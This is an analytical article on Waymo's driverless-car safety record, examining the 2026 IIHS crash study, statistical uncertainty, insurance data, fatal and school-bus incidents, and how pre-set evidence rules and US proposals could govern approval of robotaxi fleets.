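The most independent test of Waymo's safety record so far is a study IIHS published in July 2026. It found that driverless Waymo cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. To reach that figure, three researchers had to decide which of several hundred incidents were serious enough to count. One way to check the result is to calculate how many of those decisions would have to be wrong to eliminate Waymo's advantage.

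### From 1,692 records to 64 crashes

Teoh and colleagues merged duplicate entries in the federal crash records of every company that ran Level 4 cars, which left 977 incidents. They removed 239 that did not belong in the comparison, some for more than one reason. In 107 of these the automation was not driving, 88 happened off public roads, and 76 were not really crashes, as when a parking gate came down on a car. They also removed two incidents whose narratives were too incomplete to judge, which left 736 crashes.

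For each crash, the three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They always answered "yes" if an airbag had deployed. They considered a police report unlikely if someone complained of pain but left the scene. They accepted any answer that two of them agreed on and discussed the remaining cases together. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes, "maybe" for 79 and "no" for 577. They counted every "maybe" as police-reportable, which makes the driverless cars look worse.

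Waymo's cars were in 89 of the 159 police-reportable crashes, and 64 of those cars had no human driver. Only these 64 are in the final comparison, because no other company had released its mileage. For human drivers, the researchers used police-reported crashes from state databases and mileage from the Federal Highway Administration. They excluded freeways for both groups, since Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use them.

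| | Driverless Waymo cars | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable or police-reported crashes | 64 | 901,525 |
| Miles driven | 49.957 million | 221,992 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 1.28 | 4.06 |

The reduction is:

*1 − (1.28 ÷ 4.06) = 0.68, or 68%*

### Could luck or bad judgement explain the result?

The number of crashes in a given distance varies by chance, even if the cars drive equally well throughout. Statisticians usually describe this variation with the Poisson distribution, which applies to events that happen independently at a steady average rate. For a count of 64 crashes, it gives a 95% confidence interval of about 49 to 82 for the true average. Over 50 million miles, that is 0.99 to 1.64 crashes per million miles, or 60% to 76% below the human rate.

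This calculation treats the human rate as known, which is reasonable because that rate is based on 900,000 crashes. Teoh and colleagues report an almost identical interval of 60% to 75%. The true uncertainty may be somewhat larger, because one software fault could cause several crashes, which would not be independent.

The interval accounts only for chance, not for mistakes in judging the crash narratives. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had 4.06 × 49.957, or about 203, police-reportable crashes. The researchers counted 64 and rejected 308 of Waymo's other driverless crashes as too minor. At least 139 of those rejections, or 45%, would have to be wrong for Waymo to be no safer than human drivers.

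Teoh and colleagues checked their answers against any mention of police involvement in the federal data, such as an investigation. As expected, police involvement was most common in crashes they had marked "yes" (68%), followed by "maybe" (42%) and "no" (16%). They also took these figures as a sign that they had counted too many crashes, since the police had no recorded role in many of the ones they included.

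The same percentages can support the opposite conclusion, because the "no" group is so large. They imply that police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, more than the 159 the researchers counted. If the percentages also hold for Waymo's 372 driverless crashes, police were involved in about 83 of them. Using 83 instead of 64 would lower the reduction to 59%. That figure probably understates Waymo's reduction, since an officer may take an interest in a minor bump involving a robotaxi but ignore the same bump between two ordinary cars.

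| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those marked "yes" | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| Those marked "yes" or "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Estimated crashes with police involvement | 83 | 1.66 | 59% lower |
| Break-even | 203 | 4.06 | Equal |
| Every driverless crash in the sample | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |

Only a large error by the researchers would erase the difference, but smaller errors could easily move the 68% figure by ten points or more.

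A similar calculation applies to the mileage, which only Waymo can supply. Human drivers average 64 crashes in about 15.8 million miles, so Waymo's cars would have matched the human crash rate only if the company had overstated its mileage more than threefold.

### Why the cities differ

The overall result hides large differences between the four cities. The intervals below again treat the human rates as known.

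| City | Waymo's miles | Waymo's crashes | Crashes expected at the human rate | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 131 | −76% | −84% to −66% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 38 | −35% | −58% to −4% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 21 | −71% | −89% to −37% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 1.9 | +4% | −87% to +274% |

Austin is the only city where Waymo's cars had a higher crash rate than human drivers, but that comparison is based on two crashes, which are too few to support either side. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate instead of 4% higher.

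The San Francisco result is more important because the interval comes close to including no difference. But the human benchmark is a poor match, because Waymo's cars drove roughly within the city, while the human figures also cover Oakland and other surrounding areas, which may have fewer crashes per mile.

Waymo's benchmarks, which give more weight to the places where its cars drive most, suggest that the choice of area matters a great deal. Without the correction for unreported injuries, its San Francisco benchmark is about 4.6 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues calculated. In Phoenix both methods give 1.33, and in Los Angeles they give 1.69 and 1.73. The two teams' human benchmarks differ substantially only where their areas differ, so the 35% reduction in San Francisco is probably too low.

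San Francisco also accounted for 32% of Waymo's miles but only 12% of the human drivers' miles. Calculating the expected crashes for each city and adding them up corrects for this. The total is then 192 expected crashes instead of 203, which lowers the overall reduction in crashes only from 68% to 67%.

Some of the mileage data for human drivers may be wrong. In the federal figures, miles driven in Phoenix fell by 18% in 2024 while the number of crashes barely changed, so the human crash rate rose from 4.56 to 5.55 per million miles. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in how the state reports mileage. They tested whether such anomalies affected their conclusions and found no substantive effect.

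### Which crashes the cars avoid

Waymo's cars ran into the car in front in only two of the two-vehicle crashes, a rate 91% lower than for human drivers. They were also rear-ended 40% less often than human drivers, but that difference could be due to chance because there were only 13 such crashes. A smaller reduction makes sense here because a car has limited control over the driver behind it.

Single-vehicle crashes were 85% less frequent, and injury crashes were 81% less frequent. The injury figure excludes seven Waymo crashes with unknown injury severity. If all seven caused injuries, the reduction would still be about 72%.

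Crashes with cyclists were the exception. Waymo's cars had three, a rate 19% above that of human drivers, with an uncertainty interval from 62% lower to 269% higher. Waymo has since reported nine cyclist injury crashes over 271.3 million miles, where human drivers would have had 65, so the earlier excess was probably due to chance.

### Waymo's studies and the insurance claims

Waymo's researchers have repeatedly compared its cars with human drivers as the mileage has grown. They found that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths over 56.7 million miles. By the end of March 2026, the figure was 94% over more than 220 million miles, according to Waymo (2026), and three months later it was 95% over 271.3 million. In both 2026 updates, the cars also had 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 82% fewer with an airbag deployment.

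The steadiness of these figures is limited evidence of consistent safety, because each update includes all the earlier miles. About four-fifths of the June total was already in the March total, so only a large deterioration in the spring would have changed the average much.

A Waymo spokesman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Waymo, now being tested in Philly, has a safer track record*) that the IIHS study "confirms" the company's earlier analyses. The study does support Waymo's finding of fewer injury crashes, with a reduction of 81% compared with Waymo's 82%. But the two teams handled unreported crashes differently.

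We can test how much Waymo's figure depends on its choices. Its cars had about 183 injury crashes through June 2026, and its benchmark implies that human drivers would have had 1,024. More than half of those come from San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is much higher than the institute's.

| Human benchmark | Expected injury crashes | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| As Waymo calculates it | 1,024 | 82% |
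| With the lower San Francisco rate from the IIHS study | 625 | 71% |
| Without the correction for unreported crashes | 696 | 74% |
| With both changes | 425 | 57% |

The last row is too pessimistic about Waymo, since human drivers certainly leave some injuries unreported and the wider San Francisco area is a poor match for the streets where Waymo operates. Even in that row, Waymo's cars do much better than human drivers.

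Insurance claims provide a way to compare driverless cars with human drivers without relying on police reports or crash narratives. Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims, in which someone else seeks payment for damage or injury. Their study of 3.8 million miles driven by Waymo cars found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers, and no injury claims. A later study of 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Waymo cars also had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment than older cars.

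Insurance claims are also a better measure of responsibility than crash counts, because people rarely claim against a driver they hit from behind. Claims measure harm less directly, since someone who hurts only themselves has nobody to claim against. Waymo employees co-wrote both studies, so the results aren't independent of the company. But Waymo has less influence over another company's claims records than over its own descriptions of crashes.

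The institute, Waymo and Swiss Re defined crashes differently and made different assumptions about human drivers. All three found large reductions, so an error in any one method is unlikely to explain the results. An error in Waymo's mileage could affect all three, but it would have to be enormous to explain the reductions.

### Three serious crashes

Waymo's most important claim, the reduction in serious injuries, is based on the fewest crashes. Its latest figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 for human drivers over the same distance, or about 19 times as many. The 95% Poisson interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. At the upper end of that interval, human drivers would have only about 6.6 times as many serious crashes.

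The count could also rise, because Waymo classes a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks the case as "unknown" until it obtains the report. If four unknown cases turned out to be serious, the total would be 7 and the reduction would be 88%.

San Francisco accounts for about 32 of the 58 serious crashes expected of human drivers. If Waymo's benchmark for serious injuries there were 3.6 times too high, roughly the gap between the two teams' injury rates, the expected total would fall to about 35. Waymo's 3 would still be 91% fewer. The size of the reduction is uncertain, but the cars very likely cause fewer serious injuries per mile than human drivers do.

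### Deaths

Deaths are too rare to support the same conclusion. In 2025 Americans had 1.10 road deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, 271.3 million miles of driving would result in about three deaths, with about a one in twenty chance of none by luck alone. Even zero deaths would therefore have been only borderline evidence that Waymo's cars prevent them.

At least three people have died in crashes that involved driverless Waymo cars. All three cars were empty.

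In January 2025, a speeding car hit six vehicles lined up at a traffic light in San Francisco, including a Waymo. The crash killed a passenger in one of the other vehicles, as well as a dog. NBC Bay Area's Shaban reported that nobody blamed the Waymo, and that this was the first fatal US collision to involve a car with no one in the driver's seat.

In September 2025, a motorcyclist died in a crash in Tempe, near Phoenix. According to the crash report that Waymo filed with NHTSA, its car was slowing to turn right and yielding to a pedestrian when the motorcycle hit its rear left corner. The driver of another car involved fled, but police caught up with them, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo involved in deadly Tempe crash, PD says*.

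The third death was in Dallas in August 2026. Another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Waymo, according to information released by the company and the police and reported in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026).

These accounts all point to other drivers as the cause, but leaving the crashes out would bias the comparison against human drivers, because the benchmark for fatal crashes counts every vehicle involved, including those that someone else hit. At the rate in the four cities that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

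Waymo's cars were in two fatal crashes over that distance, not counting the Dallas crash, which happened after June. The interval for a count of 2 runs from 0.24 to 7.2, which is compatible with a rate anywhere from 96% lower than the human one to 21% higher. Drivers no better than average would be in two or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about one time in sixteen.

Waymo's definition of a serious crash includes deaths, so the two earlier deaths probably also account for two of its three serious crashes. Its city figures are consistent with this, as they imply two such crashes in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

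Waymo has tried to answer the question sooner with simulations. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver in each with Waymo's software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but the test included only crashes that humans had caused, so it can't reveal deaths that the software might cause where a human driver would have avoided a crash.

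### Roads, software and companies outside the comparison

Neither Waymo nor the institute has compared Waymo's cars to human drivers on freeways, although the cars now use some freeways. Freeways accounted for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the study areas. Crashes at freeway speeds are more dangerous, and a car that handles city junctions well may not handle high-speed merges as well.

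The streets in the comparison also differed. Nearly half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. The speed limit was unknown for 24% of the human crashes, which may explain part of the gap, but Waymo probably drove more on slow streets, where crashes tend to cause less harm. On the other hand, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers, which may mean that its cars did more of their driving at night. Nobody has mileage broken down by speed limit or lighting for both groups, so it isn't possible to correct for either difference.

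Driverless cars' injury rates are also lower because some of their miles are driven with no one inside to be hurt. But those empty miles add traffic. If half of a robotaxi's miles are empty, carrying a passenger one mile takes two miles of driving. At 32% of the human crash rate per mile, those two miles produce 64% as many crashes as the passenger would have had driving their own car, a reduction of 36% instead of 68%. The advantage over a human taxi would be larger, because taxis also drive empty.

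Waymo argues on its safety page that its cars would have to increase total driving by more than 80% before they caused a net increase in crashes. This understates the company's case, because if its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, replacing one human-driven mile with five Waymo miles would still reduce injury crashes by about 10%. Neither calculation includes the effect of extra congestion on other drivers.

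The IIHS data end in December 2024, and Waymo drove more than four-fifths of its 271.3 million miles after that. It changed its software several times over those miles. Waymo combines all versions in its results because splitting them would leave too few crashes to compare, and the company points out that researchers do the same with other safety technologies. But a new release can introduce a fault that earlier miles could not have revealed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes such a fault, introduced by an August 2025 update, in how the cars behaved around school buses.

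The results are also weak evidence about other companies. About 35% of the crashes involving Cruise's cars were serious enough to report to the police, compared with 18% for Waymo's. Cruise did not release its mileage, so it is unknown whether its cars crashed more often.

### School buses

Crash rates don't count dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. After the August 2025 update, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses, then drove on while the lights were still flashing. According to the recall report, Waymo had designed the software to avoid holding up public and school buses, which may be why the cars set off too soon.

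NHTSA began investigating on October 17, 2025. Waymo finished installing a software fix on November 17 and filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles in December, but the incidents continued. Austin's school district documented 19 during the school year, and Atlanta schools reported six. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, is examining the Austin cases, including one on January 12, 2026.

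On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to investigate whether the company's fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected vehicle, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

Remote staff sometimes assisted the software. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) describes a car that stopped behind a bus in Austin, received help from a human assistant in Michigan, and then drove past while the stop arms were still out. A software update may not prevent such an error if the remote staff can't see the bus properly or misunderstand the car's request.

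Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Later changes may have worked, but schools also close for much of the summer, and an illegal pass leads to a citation only if someone records it and the police act on it. A better measure would be the share of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars pass illegally, which the company could calculate from its own camera footage.

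Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and without a rate for both, nobody can say whether they do it more often than Waymo's cars. But even if human drivers are worse, Waymo has little excuse for leaving a known fault unfixed.

In a separate case on January 23, 2026, a Waymo near a school in Santa Monica hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. She had minor injuries, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation. In Waymo's statistics, this is one of about 183 injury crashes. Investigators can examine whether the car should have been driving more cautiously outside a school, which the total can't show.

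### Emergency vehicles

Driverless cars can also harm people elsewhere by delaying an ambulance or a fire engine. On July 8, 2026, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency" and asked companies for solutions.

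The letter included no company names or descriptions of specific incidents, so readers can't tell from it how common the problem is or who is responsible. Local media in Texas had reported one possible example in late May, when a Waymo in Dallas partly blocked the route of fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building.

Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, responded to the IIHS study by warning against overreacting to "a single viral video". He told Smart Cities Dive that "progress, not perfection, must be the standard". This is good advice about crashes, because researchers can compare crash rates over millions of miles. It is harder to follow for blocked ambulances, because no one publishes how often driverless cars meet emergency vehicles or how long the cars delay them. Until companies report those figures, much of the public evidence will be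 videos and complaints from fire departments.

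## Evidence rules that bind supporters and opponents alike

Waymo and its critics can draw opposite conclusions from the same crashes because each can choose which crashes to count, which human drivers to use as a comparison, and when to stop counting. Rules that settle these choices before the data are collected are harder to manipulate, because neither side knows which result they will produce. They also remove the need to ask whether a critic would have applied the same standard to the opposite result.

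### Six rules and their loopholes

| Rule | Distortion it prevents | Main cost | Way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies report miles as well as crashes | Raw counts that make large fleets look dangerous | Rivals learn where the cars drive | Add easy miles, such as empty driving at night |
| One definition of severity for humans and machines | Comparing a robotaxi's scrapes with human crashes that involved the police | Fewer crashes count, so a result takes more miles | Influence the event that decides severity, such as a tow |
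| Measures and pass marks fixed in advance | Choosing the measure that gives the desired answer | A poor measure stays in force until the next round | Fix twenty measures and publicise the one that passed |
| Coders do not know whose crash they are judging | Leniency or hostility towards a company | Someone must rewrite every account | Write accounts that make crashes sound minor |
| Raw data open to rivals | Errors that only an opponent would look for | Risks to privacy and trade secrets | Redact the most useful fields |
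| Analysts whom neither side pays or selects | Methods that favour the client | Public money, and few people are qualified | Offer the analysts jobs or grants afterwards |

Mileage reporting has to be compulsory because otherwise a company with a bad record can keep its mileage secret, and the published crash rates will cover only the companies willing to disclose theirs. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues argue in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that developers must release their mileage whether or not the government requires it. All five work for Waymo, which already releases its mileage.

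Researchers studying older technologies have sometimes used counts of a kind of crash that the technology shouldn't affect, such as being hit from behind, as a stand-in for mileage. This would not work for driverless cars. If other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often per mile, as the IIHS figures suggest, the method would underestimate the fleet's mileage at 60% of the real figure and inflate its crash rates by two-thirds.

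A single mileage total is not enough either. Scanlon and colleagues describe a study of an automated fleet in San Francisco that began in areas where human drivers crashed less than the county average. After the commercial launch, the fleet moved into busier areas, and the human crash rate for its mix of streets was more than 30% above the county average. A county-wide benchmark would have overstated the fleet's safety relative to human drivers at first and understated it later.

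Blind coding means that the people who judge a crash don't know whose it was. The three IIHS researchers tried to imagine each car without its sensors or company name, but they knew that every account they read involved an automated vehicle. A blind version would mix those accounts with an equal number about crashes involving only human-driven cars, all rewritten in the same format. Two people would separately judge each account and guess whether the car was driverless. If they guessed correctly much more than half the time, the blinding failed. Blinding removes only the coders' bias, so an auditor would still have to compare a random sample of the companies' accounts with video from the cars.

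Independent analysis is probably the hardest of the six to arrange. Scanlon and colleagues recommend peer review, sharing data with outside researchers, and working with credible third parties. They call Swiss Re an independent evaluator, although Waymo employees co-wrote both of its studies. A partner chosen by the company can do honest work, but few companies would choose one they expected to be hostile. A regulator could instead charge operators a fee per mile and choose research teams at random from qualified applicants. One cent per mile would have raised about $1 million from Waymo in the first half of 2026.

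### The RAVE checklist

Researchers already have rules for this kind of study. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) gives fifteen recommendations for comparing an automated fleet's past crashes with a benchmark, divided into 43 checks that are each either required or recommended. The checklist, whose name stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation, grew out of a two-day meeting in Washington in January 2024. It helped to prompt work on an international standard, which is at an early stage.

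Recommendation 1 is to make the crashes, miles and driving conditions comparable. Researchers must match the kinds of crash and the units, but they are only advised to adjust for differences in where and when the two groups drive. That seems too lenient, because the choice of area alone changes San Francisco's human injury rate more than threefold.

Under Recommendation 2, researchers should aim for accuracy but, where bias is likely to remain, test other assumptions or underestimate the automated cars' safety. IIHS chose to underestimate it by counting every "maybe" as a police-reportable crash. This has the advantage of showing readers that the cars are at least as safe as the study finds. But it deliberately biases the result, and a regulator who must weigh the harm of approving the cars against the harm of delaying them also needs the best estimate.

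Recommendation 3 favours directly observable outcomes, such as an airbag deployment. A change in speed could also serve as a common threshold, because crash recorders that meet the federal standard save data when a car's speed changes by 5 mph, even if no airbag deploys. Recommendation 4 supports adjusting raw figures when they are of limited use, for example to allow for unreported crashes, but requires researchers to document the method. Recommendation 5 covers statistical uncertainty. Recommendations 6 to 10 ask researchers to describe their data, methods and limitations well enough for someone with the same data to repeat the study. Researchers must also report whether a human was supervising the cars.

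Under Recommendation 11, researchers should, but do not have to, explain why they left out particular outcomes, which would help to expose selective reporting. Under Recommendation 12, they must ask a specific question. "Is a particular ADS [automated driving system] safer than human drivers?" is too broad because it names no outcome, place or comparison group. Researchers can use data to answer whether a driverless fleet has fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same area.

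The conclusions must then stay within that question (recommendation 13), and researchers should be careful about inferring the rate of severe crashes from the rate of minor ones (recommendation 14). A fleet with 80% fewer injury crashes does not necessarily have 80% fewer deaths, because the mistakes that cause fatal crashes may be different.

Recommendation 15 is to report crashes per mile instead of miles per crash, which Tesla used for years. Suppose one fleet drives 1 million miles per crash where human drivers manage 750,000, and another drives 500,000 where human drivers manage 250,000. Both go 250,000 miles further between crashes than human drivers, so they seem equally impressive. But per million miles, the first fleet has 1 crash compared with 1.33 for human drivers, a 25% reduction, while the second has 2 compared with 4, a 50% reduction.

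### Do the authors' employers matter?

Seven of the checklist's fifteen authors worked for companies developing driverless vehicles: four at Waymo, two at Cruise and one at Torc Robotics. Two worked at IIHS and two at insurance companies, including Swiss Re. The other four were at universities or research institutes. None worked for a regulator, a safety campaign group, a union or a law firm.

The two IIHS authors, Teoh and Kidd, later co-wrote the institute's study of Waymo. The Swiss Re author, Di Lillo, led the studies of Waymo's insurance claims. People who had agreed on a common approach therefore wrote all three main sources of evidence on Waymo, although the sources use different data. Any gap in that approach may affect all three.

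Most of the checks are sensible regardless of who wrote them, and several make things harder for the companies. A writer's own interest is more likely to show in what a checklist leaves out. None of the 43 checks requires researchers to set a pass mark before seeing the data, hide the company's identity from coders, release the raw data or disclose who paid for the study. The checklist also covers only crashes, so a fleet could do well in a study that met every requirement even if its cars drove past stopped school buses.

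These omissions don't show that the companies' employees kept anything out. The later paper by Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo goes further than the checklist on one of them, recommending that benchmarks be published before a fleet has driven many miles, along with the outcomes to be studied and an estimate of when the results will be statistically meaningful. But a benchmark only describes how often human drivers crash, so someone also has to decide how much better a fleet must be.

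### A pass mark fixed in advance

Suppose a regulator publishes the following rule before a new fleet arrives. The rule counts the fleet's cars involved in crashes where any vehicle's airbag deploys, regardless of fault. Human drivers on the same streets have a rate of 1.6 per million miles, close to the rate in Waymo's benchmark. The fleet must show a reduction of at least 20%, with 95% confidence, after 50 million driverless miles.

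Human drivers would average 80 such crashes over that distance, and a fleet exactly 20% safer would average 64. The regulator calculates a Poisson interval around the fleet's actual count and applies the result.

| Airbag crashes in 50 million miles | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 48 or fewer | Entirely below 64 | Approve: the fleet may expand |
| 49 to 98 | Neither entirely below 64 nor entirely above 80 | Restrict: the fleet keeps its current size and area |
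| 99 or more | Entirely above 80 | Withdraw: the cars leave the road |

A fleet must record 40% fewer crashes than human drivers to prove a 20% reduction, because some of the recorded difference could be due to luck. The regulator can also calculate how often the rule would lead to each decision.

| Fleet's true crash rate | Average crashes | Approve | Restrict | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% below human drivers | 40 | 91% | 9% | under 1% |
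| 40% below | 48 | 54% | 46% | under 1% |
| 20% below | 64 | 2% | 98% | under 1% |
| Equal | 80 | under 1% | 98% | 2% |
| 20% above | 96 | under 1% | 61% | 39% |
| 50% above | 120 | under 1% | 2% | 98% |

The rule almost never approves a fleet that is no safer than human drivers, but it usually lets a fleet that is 20% more dangerous than human drivers keep driving. A regulator who finds this unacceptable could use an 80% interval for withdrawals, which lowers the withdrawal threshold from 99 crashes to 93. The rule would then withdraw the more dangerous fleet 63% of the time, but it would also withdraw a fleet as safe as human drivers 8% of the time instead of 2%. Statistics can't determine which of these errors is worse, so the regulator should decide before anyone knows which company will benefit.

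Waymo's published record of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles would easily meet the rule in this example. But that record was public before the rule existed, so a fair test would use Waymo's next 50 million miles.

### Why repeated looks cause errors

The error rates above apply when the regulator looks at the data only once. Suppose a test requires proof that a fleet is more than 20% safer than human drivers, and the fleet is exactly 20% safer. It should fail, but with one look it has at most a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If the company can request a decision after every 50 million miles, using all its miles so far, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 7% over five looks and 10% over ten, and with unlimited looks the fleet would eventually pass.

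Opponents can exploit luck in the same way. Suppose a fleet crashes exactly as often as human drivers, and an opponent tests each month's crashes separately. Over two years, the chance that at least one month looks significantly worse than the human rate can be as high as 46%.

One solution is to fix the number of looks at the data and divide the permitted error between them. With five looks, each is allowed 0.5% instead of 2.5%. The company then has five chances to pass, but to pass at 50 million miles it can have at most 43 crashes instead of 48.

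Scanlon and colleagues warn that more data also makes selective reporting easier, because researchers can test more kinds of crash and publish only the favourable results. They also recommend choosing the period of analysis beforehand. Counting all miles since launch gives the most data but can hide a recent deterioration, while counting only the latest miles reveals it sooner but with more uncertainty. They suggest publishing results for several periods, which is sensible as long as the regulator has already named which period will decide the outcome.

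### What the American proposals would require

Federal proposals in 2026 took three approaches: asking companies to argue that their cars are safe, collecting better data, and testing how the cars drive.

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 takes the first approach. It would require each manufacturer to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system is safe enough for its intended use. It would also create a national repository of crash and mileage reports, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 7390 (119th) Bill Overview*. A truckers' association objects that the government would not have to verify the safety case before deployment, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390*. Truckers could lose work to driverless trucks, but their objection is sound because a company that writes its own safety case chooses the measures and the pass mark and, without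 an outside check, also decides whether it has passed.

The *AV Safety Data Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would give NHTSA 90 days to write rules requiring monthly mileage reports on top of the existing crash reports. Companies would have to break down the miles by model, software version, location, road type and whether anyone was in the car, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 4376 (119th) Bill Overview*. These details would address several criticisms of Waymo's figures by letting researchers calculate injury rates excluding miles driven with no one in the car, compare freeways with freeways, and see whether a new software version had made the cars worse.

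The bill would also make companies report unplanned stoppages, according to Senator Edward Markey's office (2026). These reports could show how often stalled cars block traffic. Congress.wiki says that NHTSA would publish the data in machine-readable form and could reduce the requirements after ten years. The bill would give supporters and opponents the same data, but it does not define how safe a fleet must be.

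NHTSA plans to test driving skills, which it calls "behavioral competencies". Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants objective standards that let a manufacturer "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Such tests could reveal faults that don't show up in crash rates. The article reports that Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway driving after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. A regulator could test for that behavior without waiting for someone to get hurt. But passing the tests would not show that a fleet crashes less often than human drivers.

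| Proposal | Are miles reported? | Who sets the pass mark? | Last confirmed status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELF DRIVE Act | Yes | Largely the company, in its safety case | In a House committee, August 2026 |
| AV Safety Data Act | Yes, monthly and in detail | Nobody | Introduced in both chambers, with no progress in the Senate by June 2026 |
| NHTSA rulemaking | Not part of the July announcement | NHTSA, through driving tests | Early planning, with a first request for comment due in October 2026 |

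There is no sign that any of the three had taken effect by December 2026. A House subcommittee voted 12 to 11 on February 10 to send the SELF DRIVE Act to the full committee, according to Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that the objections included concerns about insufficient data.

Morrison aims to finish NHTSA's rule before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. In September, the US Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* promised the first safety standards for the competency of automated vehicles. In July, NHTSA separately asked for comments on interim guidance. City transport officials replied that the guidance should address cars that emergency crews can't move quickly, according to NACTO's *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026).

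The agency's record suggests all these timetables are optimistic. Congress ordered it to issue 22 rules between 2012 and 2015. By 2022 it had completed six, all late, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). Its staff also fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026.

### Trade secrets

Companies could make only a weak argument against reporting mileage by objecting that open data would help their competitors. Waymo has published its miles for map cells of roughly one square kilometre since late 2024, and it is still by far the largest operator. It has also supported federal collection of mileage data, according to *Congressman wants to know how often driverless cars block police public transit* (2025), from the office of Kevin Mullin, who introduced the House version of the AV Safety Data Act.

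The objection is stronger for video, sensor recordings and the exact routes of individual trips, which could reveal how the software works or where a passenger lives. One compromise is to give the data to an intermediary. Carmakers that together hold nearly 70% of the American market contribute data on driver assistance to a partnership called PARTS. The nonprofit MITRE handles the data so that companies can't identify one another's results.

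PARTS publishes results for the technology as a whole, which would not be enough for driverless cars. Each company runs its own software, and city officials need to know whether the particular fleet on their streets is safe. An intermediary could publish each company's crash rate while keeping the recordings confidential. It could also let rivals and critics check the calculations in a secure room, without taking copies.

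### Gaming the rules

When rules are fixed, companies know what to optimise. A company could lower its fleet's crash rate by driving empty cars around quiet suburbs at night. The regulator can remove most of the benefit by comparing the fleet's crashes with the number expected from human drivers driving the same distance on the same streets and at the same hours. Easy miles would then add little to the number of crashes the fleet has to stay below.

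Driving tests are easier to game than crash rates. If companies know that the test bus will stop on a straight road in daylight, their software may learn to handle that situation and little else. NHTSA could publish the kinds of situation and the criteria for passing, but vary the position of the bus, the weather and the other traffic so that companies can't prepare for the exact test.

Regulators can also combine early warnings with crash counts. TRL's *Minimum Dataset Specification*, a British proposal on what automated vehicles should record, distinguishes leading from lagging measures. Crashes are lagging measures because the harm has already happened. Illegal passes of school buses could serve as a leading measure. Tracking both would make it easier to catch a company that improved one at the expense of the other.

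Some rules will still turn out badly, so the regulator must be able to change them. Any change should apply only to miles the fleet has not yet driven. Otherwise, either side could respond to an unwelcome result by asking for a more favorable measure.

### When delay costs lives

Demanding more evidence can cause injuries. By Waymo's latest figures, human drivers would have about ten more crashes with serious injuries or deaths than its cars over 50 million miles. If a rule delayed 50 million miles of driving by such a fleet, and each mile would have replaced one driven by a human, the delay would cause about ten more of these crashes. If the fleet were more dangerous than human drivers, the delay would prevent crashes.

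The rule in the example limits this drawback because the cars keep driving while the evidence accumulates. At its pace in early 2026, Waymo would cover 50 million miles in about three months, but a small company that drives 1 million miles a year would need 50 years.

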